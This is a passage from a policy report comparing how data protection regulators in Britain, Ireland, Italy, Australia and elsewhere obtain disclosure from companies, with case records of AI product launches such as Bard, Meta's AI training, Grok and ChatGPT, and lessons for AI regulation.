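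Large reductions in fines may encourage companies to be open, but they can also make the regulator look weak. In November 2025 more than 70 civil liberties groups, academics and privacy advocates asked a parliamentary committee to investigate a collapse in ICO enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper quotes their complaint that the ICO had significantly lowered some fines, but says the ICO continued to punish security failings.

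### Australia before and after its first penalty

Australia introduced mandatory breach notification in February 2018, and no court imposed a civil penalty under the country's Privacy Act for more than seven years afterwards. An organisation must notify the regulator as soon as practicable once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach is likely to cause serious harm. If it only suspects such a breach, it has 30 days to assess whether one has occurred, which gives a company reluctant to report a reason to stay uncertain for as long as it can.

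The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) complained repeatedly about delays. In 2023 it described a technology supplier hit by ransomware. The supplier told its healthcare customers but refused to give the OAIC a list of them until it received a formal demand, as iTnews' *Australian authorities tire of excuses, delays on data breach disclosure* reports. Another company asked for 10 to 12 weeks to finish an analysis before answering any questions. The OAIC responded to such arguments by saying that organisations in doubt should presume a reportable breach had occurred.

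The regulator had made similar complaints more than two years earlier, so guidance and publicity had not solved the problem, though they may still have helped the many companies its complaints didn't cover. In 2024 the OAIC announced a move towards enforcement and said it now had higher expectations of organisations. It also said it took regulatory action over only a small portion of breaches.

The first penalty came in October 2025, when the Federal Court ordered the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) to pay A$5.8 million. Jarvis, Sones and Devonshire (2025) set out the facts in *Australian Information Commissioner secures civil penalty for dark web health information leak*. In February 2022 a criminal group attacked Medlab, a business whose assets ACL had bought two months earlier, and threatened to publish its data. ACL hired a security firm, which dismissed the threat as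 a negotiating tactic and closed its investigation within days. The firm had monitored only three of more than 127 affected computers.

In June the group published records on more than 223,000 people, including health information. ACL learned of this the same day but took 24 days to tell the OAIC. The court thought two or three days would have been practicable, since a notification needs only a description of the breach, the kind of data involved and advice for those affected.

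Most of the penalty, A$4.2 million, was for poor security. ACL paid A$800,000 for failing to assess the attack properly and another A$800,000 for notifying late. The assessment penalty punished ACL for not finding out, and such penalties weaken the incentive Pfaff and Sanchirico describe for companies to stay ignorant. But the court could see how little ACL had learned only because the criminals later published the data.

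Reporting figures do not clearly show that the threat of penalties changed behaviour. In December 2022, after the ACL attack, parliament raised the maximum penalty from about A$2.2 million to at least A$50 million. Notifications fell by 16 per cent to 409 in the first half of 2023. They rose to 483 in the second half, when the OAIC sued ACL, and then to 527 and 595 in the two halves of 2024. They fell to 532 in the first half of 2025.

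The later increase is consistent with companies taking the lawsuits seriously, but it could also reflect more attacks. All these figures predate the court's decision, so they cannot show the effect of the first penalty. Counts from after the decision would also depend on the number of attacks. Reporting delays may be easier to study, because the OAIC can ask each company when it discovered a breach and compare that date with the date it reported.

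### The cyberattacks that companies hide

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, used share prices to study hidden breaches. They examined 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when outsiders found out. Companies treated the other 86 attacks as too minor to matter.

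Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 per cent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 per cent after outsiders revealed a hidden one. The fall was 4.83 per cent when the company had kept quiet for at least two weeks. Two other measures of damage, the companies' own estimates and an index based on the number and kind of records stolen, also indicated that companies withheld news of the worse attacks.

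Amir and colleagues use these figures to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses. They use Dye's model, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. Investors mark down a silent company's shares by the probability that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. Managers disclose an attack if disclosing it would reduce the share price by less than staying silent would.

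The calculation uses the largest loss companies are willing to disclose. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that limit, the limit is twice their average, or 1.44 per cent. Dividing this by the average loss from hidden attacks, 3.56 per cent, gives 40 per cent. On this estimate, managers disclose when investors already believe there is at least a 40 per cent chance of an attack.

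The 40 per cent figure depends on the model because nobody asked investors what they believed. Without the assumption that disclosed losses are evenly spread, the same data give a minimum of 20 per cent. Using share prices over three days instead of a month gives 45 per cent. The fall in share price after a hidden attack is revealed may include a punishment for hiding it, in which case the true level of suspicion is higher. Outsiders are also more likely to notice severe attacks, so the hidden attacks in the sample may be worse than those nobody found. This could exaggerate the difference in severity between hidden and disclosed attacks, but the finding that companies hide worse attacks than they disclose is still more secure than the 40 per cent figure.

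Companies that hid attacks tended to have fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance, which fits the idea that companies disclose when others are likely to find out. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that the real reason for silence is often fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosure. Yet technology companies were more likely to disclose, even though the researchers expected them to face a higher risk of litigation. Investors can sue over concealment as well as over the attack, so a higher risk of litigation does not always favour silence.

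If developers behave like the companies in this study, they will rarely volunteer a bad result from a private test. A regulator could discourage silence by routinely asking for test results instead of waiting for a rumour.

Clearer legal duties may also encourage disclosure. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares on news of an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required the company to report it than where the law left more to managers' judgement. The study measured trading rather than reporting, so it is only indirect evidence that a clearer law would have made managers report the attack.

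## Interviews and programme reviews: how organisations respond to privacy regulators' styles

Researchers have interviewed privacy officers, lawyers and security staff to learn how people inside an organisation decide what to look for, write down and pass on. One regulator has also reviewed its own attempt to rely less on fines. This evidence is less exact than counts of breach reports and fines, which show little about those decisions, but it covers many matters that never become a breach report.

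### What privacy officers told researchers

In the 2000s the United States had no general privacy statute and no dedicated privacy regulator, yet large companies were appointing senior privacy officers and giving them staff. To learn why, Bamberger and Mulligan (*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, 2011) interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders.

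The officers gave much of the credit to the FTC, which enforces a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. They could not be sure what the agency would object to next, so they had to look for problems that no rule mentioned. The FTC also held workshops and published reports, so the officers could learn of its concerns before it brought a case. State breach notification laws also helped, because once companies had to tell customers about breaches, directors took more interest in privacy and the officers could get money more easily.

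Bamberger and Mulligan then used interviews and questionnaires in Germany, Spain and France for *Privacy in Europe* (2013). Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added Britain and compared the four European countries and the United States. It found the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to set up compliance procedures without building privacy into product design.

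Germany, Spain and France were all applying the same EU directive at the time, so the differences between their companies probably came more from their regulators and institutions than from the principles in the law. German law required most companies to appoint an independent data protection officer, who could consult the authority in doubtful cases. These officers tended to treat data protection as part of a wider ethical duty and worked with experts throughout the company. Spanish officers were more isolated and spent more time checking that the company followed specific rules. French companies had long dealt with their authority mainly by filing declarations and requesting authorisation, although Bamberger and Mulligan saw signs that this was changing.

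Spain's authority was known for some of the highest privacy fines in Europe, but the American officers also worried about enforcement, so the comparison does not show that friendly regulators work better than strict ones. The difference was in the kind of duty being enforced. A company with a detailed rule can stop looking for problems once it has complied, while one with a broad duty has to keep asking what the regulator might think. A broad duty also needs an active regulator, because otherwise companies can interpret it however they like. Unless companies can talk to that regulator, they have to guess what it wants.

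Interviews are good for finding motives researchers had not thought of, such as the help breach laws gave privacy officers in arguments over budgets. They are much weaker evidence of how common a practice is. Bamberger and Mulligan chose American officers with good reputations, who probably worked for unusually careful companies. Privacy officers also have reason to describe their work as important. Waldman (2018), who builds on this research, argues that privacy has to be a priority for the engineers who design products. His own interviews suggested that privacy officers' commitments often failed to reach those engineers.

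Five countries are also too few to separate the effect of the regulator's style from other differences between the countries. German works councils, for example, give employees a say in how companies monitor them. The interviews concern how well companies manage privacy, which is only indirectly related to disclosure. A capable privacy office is more likely to find a problem and to know which official to call, but management may still decide not to report it.

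noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports that privacy professionals consider fines the most effective way to make companies comply. noyb is a campaign group that brings complaints against companies and wants more enforcement, so it has an interest in this result. Still, the finding is compatible with what the American officers said, since they valued the FTC's openness partly because the agency might act against them.

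### The style an authority announces and the one it can afford

Regulators may not behave as they say they do, though comparisons between countries usually assume that they do. Sivan-Sevilla tested this assumption in *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* (2024) by surveying 18 European data protection authorities, interviewing some of their employees and comparing their strategies with their actions. Almost half had strategies that relied heavily on deterrence, but many of those authorities lacked the staff and expertise to carry them out.

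The study also looked for links between particular enforcement choices and combinations of conditions such as an authority's capacity, its source of funding and public interest in privacy. It did not measure how companies responded. But a company with experienced lawyers will soon notice whether an authority finishes its investigations, and an authority that threatens large fines but rarely imposes them may have neither a credible threat nor a good relationship with companies.

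noyb calculates that on average only 1.3 per cent of cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This overstates the weakness of enforcement, because many cases are small complaints that even a strict regulator would settle without one. A better measure would be the share of serious violations that led to a fine, but that requires someone to decide which violations were serious.

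### Why companies avoid written findings

A regulator can only learn what someone at the company knows, and lawyers sometimes try to limit what people there know. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. They found that after an attack, a company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires the investigators and directs their work.

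American courts often let companies withhold from the other side their communications with lawyers and documents their lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit. To strengthen that protection, lawyers may restrict who at the company sees investigators' findings, tell the investigators to leave out recommendations, or ask them not to write a final report. Customers' lawyers can then obtain little, even if a court later rejects the claim to secrecy.

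A case against the bank Capital One shows why lawyers worry about giving regulators frank reports. After a large data breach in 2019, customers sued, and in 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand over its investigators' report. The bank already had a contract with the same investigators for similar work, and it had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The judge took these facts as evidence that the bank would have commissioned the report even without a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer could conclude that sharing a frank report with a regulator makes it easier for customers to obtain.

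This limits every kind of regulator. An investigator with the power to demand documents cannot obtain a report that was never written. A supervisor on good terms with the company may get an honest account from its engineers and still not learn the cause of the attack, because the engineers were never told. The company can also truthfully say that it doesn't know what went wrong, which makes its silence less suspicious. A regulator's promise of leniency does little to help, because the lawyers are mainly worried about lawsuits.

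The people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed have biases. Technical investigators may resent taking instructions from lawyers, and insurers want more information than companies like to give them. The interviews also can't show how many reports go unwritten. But lawyers have little reason to invent practices that make them look bad, so their accounts of what they do are fairly credible.

One remedy would be to protect companies' investigations from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer directs them, while requiring companies to give the findings to the regulator. Studies of American states that protected environmental audits in a similar way found no visible increase in disclosure, but they counted reports to the regulator, so they could not show whether companies investigated more thoroughly or wrote more down.

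### Prior consultation and the incentive to rate a risk lower

Article 36 of the GDPR requires a company to consult the data protection authority before starting a project if the company's impact assessment finds that the risk would remain high despite its safeguards. The company must hand over the assessment and explain the safeguards. If the authority thinks the project would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen if the project is complex. It can suspend these deadlines while it waits for information, and it can forbid the project.

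The company and the regulator can discuss a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, as they can under cooperative supervision. But the company rates the risk itself, and by writing "medium" instead of "high" it can start at once and avoid a possible ban.

Suppose waiting to consult the authority would cost a company €4 million in lost sales, and the company expects a €10 million fine if the authority later finds that it should have consulted. A company that cares only about money would consult only if it thought the chance of that finding was above 40 per cent. The actual chance is probably much lower, because the authority would have to read the assessment and then show that the rating was wrong.

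Formal consultations appear to be far rarer than breach notifications, but a count of them could not show whether companies abuse the system. The rule is supposed to make companies reduce risks until they no longer need to consult, so a low number could mean either that the rule is working or that companies are rating risks too low. An authority could find out by having its own experts re-rate a random sample of assessments in which companies rated the risk just below high.

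A company can also avoid consulting the regulator by never doing an impact assessment, because the duty to consult depends on the assessment's result. In October 2026 Britain's ICO announced a reprimand for London's Metropolitan Police, whose staff had used an unapproved platform to share information about suspected shoplifters. According to the ICO, the force opened about 500 accounts without first completing an impact assessment.

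### Sandboxes for uncertain projects

In a regulatory sandbox, officials help an organisation develop a new product while it is still unclear how the law applies. The ICO opened one for data protection in 2019. It received 64 applications in the first round and accepted 10 projects, from organisations including Heathrow Airport, the drug company Novartis and the health service's technology agency. Norway's authority chose four of 25 applicants for its first AI sandbox in 2021. That year, France's authority chose four of more than 60 health projects for its full programme and gave eight others lighter support.

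Sandbox participants told officials about plans and doubts they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Onfido, a British company that checks identities by comparing photographs of faces, worked with the ICO on how it could lawfully use personal data to find and reduce bias in its software. Norway's welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave. Before putting the system to use, it learned through the Norwegian sandbox that its legal basis for training a model on old case files was uncertain.

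The sandboxes gave participants modest legal protection. The ICO assured them that an accidental breach of the law during the project would not immediately lead to enforcement, but customers could still sue. The French authority stressed that its sandbox did not suspend any legal requirement, and the Norwegian authority could not exempt anyone from the law either. The main benefit was advice from the officials who would later judge the product. This resembles the American tax programme, where companies showed officials their doubtful claims in return for an early answer.

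Applicants are likely to follow the same pattern as in the tax programme. An organisation with a promising project and an honest legal question has much to gain from applying, while one that suspects its existing product is illegal has good reason not to volunteer it. Officials then choose among the applicants, often favouring projects with a clear public benefit. The published reports on sandbox projects are also biased, because both the regulator and the participant want the project to look worthwhile. They are good evidence that organisations will discuss unsolved problems with a regulator, but they can't show whether the same organisations would disclose a serious failure. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up similar schemes for AI.

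### Reprimands instead of fines in Britain

The ICO has also tried relying less on fines across the whole public sector. In June 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial in which the ICO would fine public bodies only for the most egregious breaches. In other cases it would use published reprimands and other powers, and work more closely with senior officials. In *Statement on the public sector approach*, Edwards (2024) said he had wanted his office to join conversations early instead of looking in from outside. He argued that fines on public bodies take money from public services, so the victims of a breach suffer twice.

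The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) reports that the ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, compared with 39 in the two years before. It puts the fines affected by the policy at £1.2 million and estimates that they would otherwise have totalled £23.2 million. That estimate includes several decisions made after the trial ended and uses proposed fines, which organisations might have argued down. A £10 million proposed fine for the Department for Education makes up more than two-fifths of the estimate.

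After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to remove sensitive details from a document, seven of the ten departments that answered a survey said they had changed their own procedures. Several data protection officers in central government said the threat of public criticism got senior managers' attention, and one thought it mattered much more than a fine. Another said it helped that the ICO still fined some bodies, because the risk of a fine remained real.

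Of the 22 officers from central government and the devolved administrations who completed the final survey, eight thought closer engagement had improved compliance and eight saw no change. Ten had improved their procedures or introduced new ones because of the policy.

Results were worse in the rest of the public sector, such as councils, hospitals and police forces. The ICO concentrated its extra engagement on central government but reduced fines across the public sector, so these bodies faced a weaker threat of fines and received little of the extra engagement. Officers there told the ICO that it had become harder to get money and attention for data protection. One had avoided publicising the policy because staff were more careful if they thought a fine was possible.

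This contrast is probably the most useful evidence in the review. It suggests that an authority should not reduce penalties before it has the staff to build the relationships meant to replace them. The comparison is rough, because central government differs from a hospital or a police force in many other ways, and the ICO used different methods to gather the two groups' opinions.

The ICO's own economists carried out the review. They had not designed or run the trial, and they published plenty of criticism, but they worked for the organisation whose policy they were judging. The people they questioned were answering their own regulator, which may have made them less critical. For data protection officers, the policy protected their employers' budgets but also removed a threat that gave the officers influence. A self-evaluation like this can show how a policy worked in practice and what side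 effects it had, but it cannot reliably measure whether the policy improved compliance, especially without a comparison group.

### What a rise in breach reports could mean

Public-sector reports of data breaches rose by 5 per cent in the first year of the trial and by another 19 per cent in the second. Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), the letter in which campaigners and academics asked Parliament for an inquiry, cites an average increase of 11 per cent as evidence that the policy fails to deter careless handling of data.

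The same increase could be good news if public bodies had become less afraid to report. The ICO says it never expected to link changes in these figures to the trial, since the figures also depend on cyberattacks and on when organisations discover a breach. Central government was the only part of the public sector where reports did not rise in both years, and it was where the ICO did most to build relationships. That could mean engagement prevented breaches or did nothing to encourage reporting. Comparing public bodies with private companies over the same years would help a little, because the policy did not apply to companies.

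The average number of complaints from the public per quarter rose by 8 per cent after the policy began, and by 21 per cent in the justice sector. This rise is harder to explain as a sign of openness. But people also complain about delays in getting copies of their records, so complaints are a poor measure of hidden breaches.

Edwards decided to keep the policy. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) credits early engagement with helping the health service launch a £330 million data platform, and says the office has now clarified when it may impose a fine. Failing to report a breach can still contribute to a fine. The ICO's *Police Scotland fined £66k and reprimanded following serious data mishandling* says that in 2026 the office fined the force £66,000 for mishandling the contents of a person's phone and, among other failings, not reporting the breach within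 72 hours. The office reduced the fine because the force is a public body.

### The Afghan data leak

The hardest test of the policy was a data leak at the Ministry of Defence. In February 2022 an official sent out a spreadsheet with details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook, and notified the ICO three days later. According to *How Exposed?* (Erdos, 2025), the leak put almost 100,000 people at risk, including applicants' relatives.

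The ICO decided not to open a formal investigation. A court order kept the leak secret from the public and most of Parliament for nearly two years, so the ICO was one of the few bodies that could question the ministry. According to Arab News, Edwards later told a parliamentary committee that his office had relied on the ministry's honesty. The Independent found that officials had kept no notes of the decision at the time. In December 2023, four months after learning of the spreadsheet, the ICO fined the same ministry £350,000 over a much smaller leak of Afghans' email addresses.

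Edwards defended the decision by saying that secrecy rules and a shortage of security-vetted staff made an investigation impractical (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *Afghan data breach probe would have been impractical, UK watchdog tells lawmakers*). He also said that a government inquiry had already identified the causes, and that working with ministries to raise standards would achieve more. These are reasonable arguments against duplicating an inquiry, but they don't explain why the ICO kept no record that others could check.

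The ministry disclosed the leak, although it had little choice once the data was on Facebook. As with Southwest Airlines, the problem was how the regulator handled the disclosure. An AI regulator could easily face the same problem, because a report explaining how a model helps to build a weapon would also be too sensitive for most of its staff to read. The regulator would need vetted experts and secure records before the first such report arrived.

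## Case records of data protection regulators and AI products

Since 2020, data protection authorities in Ireland, Italy and Britain have questioned large technology companies about AI products and other new services. Enough of the record is public to show what each company disclosed, when, and why.

Most of the cases are Irish because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads its cross-border cases. For Google, Meta and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

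### Short notice in Dublin

On 3 February 2020, Facebook told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would launch a dating service in the EU ten days later. It supplied no impact assessment, according to the *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020). DPC officials inspected Facebook's Dublin offices on 10 February and gathered the documents themselves. The next evening, Facebook told the DPC that it had postponed the launch.

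Facebook said it had no legal duty to notify the DPC of launches or give it documents, Newstalk reported. It told AFP, in a story carried by Rappler, that it had completed the assessment before the planned launch and shared it on request. Its legal claim had some basis, because whether a company must consult the authority depends on how the company itself rates the risk.

Facebook Dating opened in 32 European countries in October 2020, eight months late. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) lists the changes Facebook made during the delay. Facebook agreed not to use data about sexual preference or religious belief for advertising, and to keep sensitive data from the dating service out of its main service. It also moved "prefer not to say" to the top of the list of religions and made clearer at sign-up that Dating was a Facebook product. Most of these changes concerned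 wording and settings, but the agreement on advertising limited what Facebook could earn from the data.

The same annual report describes a case in which Facebook came forward much earlier. In early 2019 it told the DPC about plans for software that would scan posts for signs that a user was suicidal and alert the police or voluntary organisations. The DPC questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities. In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software only to remove posts that broke its rules, and the DPC had no significant concerns about that. Almost two years after disclosing the plan, Facebook still could not use the software for its main purpose. If the software would have saved lives, the delay did harm as well as protecting privacy.

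In June 2023, Google told the DPC that it intended to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. Graham Doyle, the DPC's deputy commissioner, said it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment, Silicon Republic reported. The DPC asked for an assessment and for answers to further questions "as a matter of urgency", according to The Decoder. Google delayed the launch by about a month. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes the DPC as saying that Google had increased transparency and changed users' controls. Google also agreed to send the DPC a review after three months.

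People in Britain had been using Bard since March. On 15 June the ICO (2023) wrote to Google asking for any impact assessments of Bard or of PaLM 2, the language model behind it. Google faced much the same request from two regulators in the same week, but only the DPC could make it before Bard launched in its jurisdiction.

Engagement between Google and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) over Bard's European launch changed the product within a month, but it did not settle whether Google had developed PaLM 2 lawfully. Fifteen months later, in September 2024, the DPC began a formal inquiry into whether Google had met any duty to assess the risks before it used Europeans' data to develop the model (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

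### Meta's pause and the court case against X

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts and comments by adults in Europe. The plan was due to take effect on 26 June. The DPC raised concerns, and in early June the campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. Meta paused it on 14 June.

The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) attributes Meta's pause to intensive engagement with the company. CAIDP's *Meta Pauses Launch of AI Models in Europe Amid Privacy Concerns* also credits noyb's complaints and other European authorities. Irish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention* reports that Meta said it had already incorporated the DPC's feedback, and that the DPC then asked it to hold off. The DPC therefore seems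 to have become firmer shortly before the pause, which may be because of the complaints, although it could also have reached that view independently.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board issued one in December 2024. Meta revised its plan and scheduled training to begin on 27 May 2025. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had by then given users longer notice and a simpler objection form, added filters to the training data and the model's output, and updated its risk assessments. The DPC also required a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards were working.

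Users still had to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts, whereas noyb wanted Meta to get their consent first. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May, finding after a preliminary review that Meta's plan was lawful. The DPC's decision to accept an objection form was therefore at least legally defensible.

X had also been in contact with the DPC, but on 7 May 2024 it began training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts without waiting for the regulator. In July users noticed a default setting that allowed this. The DPC said it was surprised, because it had been discussing the matter with X for months. According to noyb, X started the training while a formal prior consultation was still under way.

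In early August the DPC asked the High Court for an urgent order, saying X had refused to stop. It applied under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which allows it to seek an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of data (Silicon Republic, *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*, 2024). On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts. The case ended on 4 September, when X promised to permanently delete the data it had used between 7 May and 1 August and not to process it, according to The Journal. The Data Protection Commission (2024) said it had never used this power as lead authority before.

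After a few days in court, the DPC obtained a promise from X that it had failed to get through months of discussion. But the promise covered less than three months of data, and the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025, and another in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated.

Engagement with Meta took much longer but produced a wider range of changes, and Meta made them before it started training on the posts. The difference has a lot to do with the companies' own choices, since Meta waited for an answer and X did not. Meta may have waited partly because it knew the DPC could go to court.

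### The dispute over Irish supervision

Critics have long said that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is too lenient with the companies it oversees. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, reported that 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. In 2023 the ICCL reported that the European Data Protection Board had overruled three-quarters of the DPC's decisions in cross-border investigations and called for tougher action. The ICCL also criticised the DPC for closing more than 80 per cent of cross-border complaints through amicable settlements.

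Two fines support the critics. The DPC proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data, but raised the fine to €225 million after the Board intervened in 2021. In 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, though its draft decision had proposed no fine. That penalty makes up about 30 per cent of the Irish total in DLA Piper's survey, so the total overstates how severely the DPC would have fined companies on its own.

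The DPC disputed the ICCL's figures. It said in 2022 that it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority. That count included every complaint the DPC had closed, including settled ones, while the ICCL looked at decisions in major cases. The DPC also said it had imposed two-thirds of all data protection fines issued in Europe in 2022.

The Data Protection Commission defends engagement on the grounds that it can change a product before anyone is harmed. In its 2025 statement on Meta, the Commission said that its work with AI companies had led several of them to add safeguards before launching in the EU. It made a similar argument about complaints in its 2020 annual report, warning that long formal procedures take staff away from problems that affect more people.

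The accusation that the DPC is soft fits its fines better than its handling of new products. It searched Facebook's offices within a week of hearing about Facebook Dating, delayed Bard's launch and took X to court. But outsiders can see only the changes that companies agreed to make, not the requests they refused, so they cannot tell whether Meta's list of safeguards was most of what the DPC wanted or a small part of it.

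That secrecy is harder to accept when people move from technology companies to the regulator. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former head of public policy at Facebook's Irish office as one of the DPC's three commissioners. The ICCL complained to the European Commission, and the government said the selection process had been independent. Such an appointment gives outsiders more reason to want records they can check, though it does not show that the regulator is captured.

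### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's authority, the Garante, started with an order. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an investigation. Its concerns soon widened to include whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using personal data in training and whether it kept young children off the service.

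On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. On 11 April, after talks with the company, the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data for training and created a form for objecting to that use. New users had to give their date of birth, and the site turned away those under 13. OpenAI did not have a full solution for people who wanted to correct false statements about themselves, and said it was still researching one. In September it told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it had hired an outside company to check the ages of Italian users.

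The Garante also sent two formal requests for information. OpenAI answered with details of its training data, more than 99 per cent of which came from public sources, and supplied its impact assessment and other internal documents. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the decision imposing the fine, records that the first draft of the assessment was from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and that a separate document justifying the use of personal data had no date. The Garante therefore concluded that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it started training.

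OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected so many users. At a hearing, it praised the Garante's guidance and said the measures it had taken in response were now part of how the company worked. OpenAI had good reason to say this because it faced a fine, but it did change its website within a month of the order.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which it divided into three parts:

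- €9 million for failings over the legal basis, information for users and age checks
- €5.68 million for not carrying out a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered
- €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the March breach

OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish regulator, the DPC, but not to the Italian one, the Garante. It said that it notified the DPC on 23 March 2023, within the 72-hour limit, and assumed that the DPC would pass the information on. OpenAI was then setting up an Irish subsidiary, but it had no EU office at the time of the breach, so the one-stop shop did not apply and it had to notify the Garante directly. The Garante treated this violation as minor, partly because OpenAI had reported the breach to the wrong authority rather than hiding it, and because the bug had potentially affected only 440 users in Italy.

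When it brought the charge, the Garante also argued that by emailing the people affected, OpenAI had in effect admitted the breach was high-risk. OpenAI said it had contacted them voluntarily. If a regulator uses a company's warning to customers as evidence against that company, other companies' lawyers may advise sending fewer warnings.

The Garante fined OpenAI almost 18 times as much over its publicity campaign as for failing to report a data breach. OpenAI had bought newspaper space and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante regarded this as disobeying an order, for which the GDPR sets a higher maximum fine than for failing to report a breach. This difference gives a company a strong reason to comply once the regulator has intervened, but much less reason to report a breach the regulator has not discovered.

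### The annulment in Rome

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the whole decision. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken any privacy rule.

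The Garante had tried to separate ongoing violations from those that had ended. It sent Ireland the question of ChatGPT's false statements about people, because that problem continued, and kept the rest. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a European Data Protection Board opinion that a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. It also noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

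The ruling weakens the threat of a fine from any regulator other than the lead authority. A company that enters the European market without an office there can face investigations in several countries, then open an office and have the unfinished cases moved to one regulator. OpenAI had other reasons to open an office in Ireland, including a growing European business, and the court did not accuse it of trying to escape the Garante. But a company choosing where to open its European office now has more reason to consider how strict the local regulator is, so the argument about Irish supervision matters outside Ireland too.

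OpenAI made the 2023 changes in response to a temporary order, which it obeyed within days. The fine came another 19 months later, and its annulment in court did not undo those changes.

### Britain and Snap's My AI

Snap, which runs the messaging service Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to all British users in April. Snap built it on OpenAI's technology. Many Snapchat users are teenagers. The ICO opened an investigation that June. Snap had written an impact assessment before the launch, so the dispute was about the assessment's quality.

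In October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, especially to children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot in Britain until it produced an adequate assessment. Snap said that My AI had been through a thorough privacy review, and that the company would work with the ICO.

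Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and showed the ICO what it had done to reduce the risks. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or a final notice, and My AI stayed available throughout. The ICO warned other companies to assess the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

The notice resembles the warning step in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The threat was specific, and Snap could end it by producing an assessment that satisfied the ICO. The notice's weakness was timing, since millions of people had been able to use the chatbot for more than a year before the ICO was satisfied.

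### The cases side by side

| Product and regulator | How the regulator learned | Main tool | What the company supplied or changed | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Dating, Ireland | Facebook gave ten days' notice | Office inspection, then talks | Documents; limits on advertising; clearer sign-up | 8 months' delay | Launched October 2020 |
| Google Bard, Ireland | Google gave notice in the week of launch | Questions and talks | Answers; more transparency; new user controls | About 1 month's delay | Launched July 2023; inquiry into PaLM 2 from September 2024 |
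| Meta's AI training, Ireland | Meta gave about three months' notice | Talks, then a European opinion | Revised assessments; longer notice; simpler objection form; data filters | 11 months' delay | Training allowed from May 2025 |
| X's Grok, Ireland | Contact with X, which started before talks ended | High Court application | Promise to delete and not use the data | Days to suspend; 4 weeks to end the case | Permanent promise; formal inquiries from 2025 |
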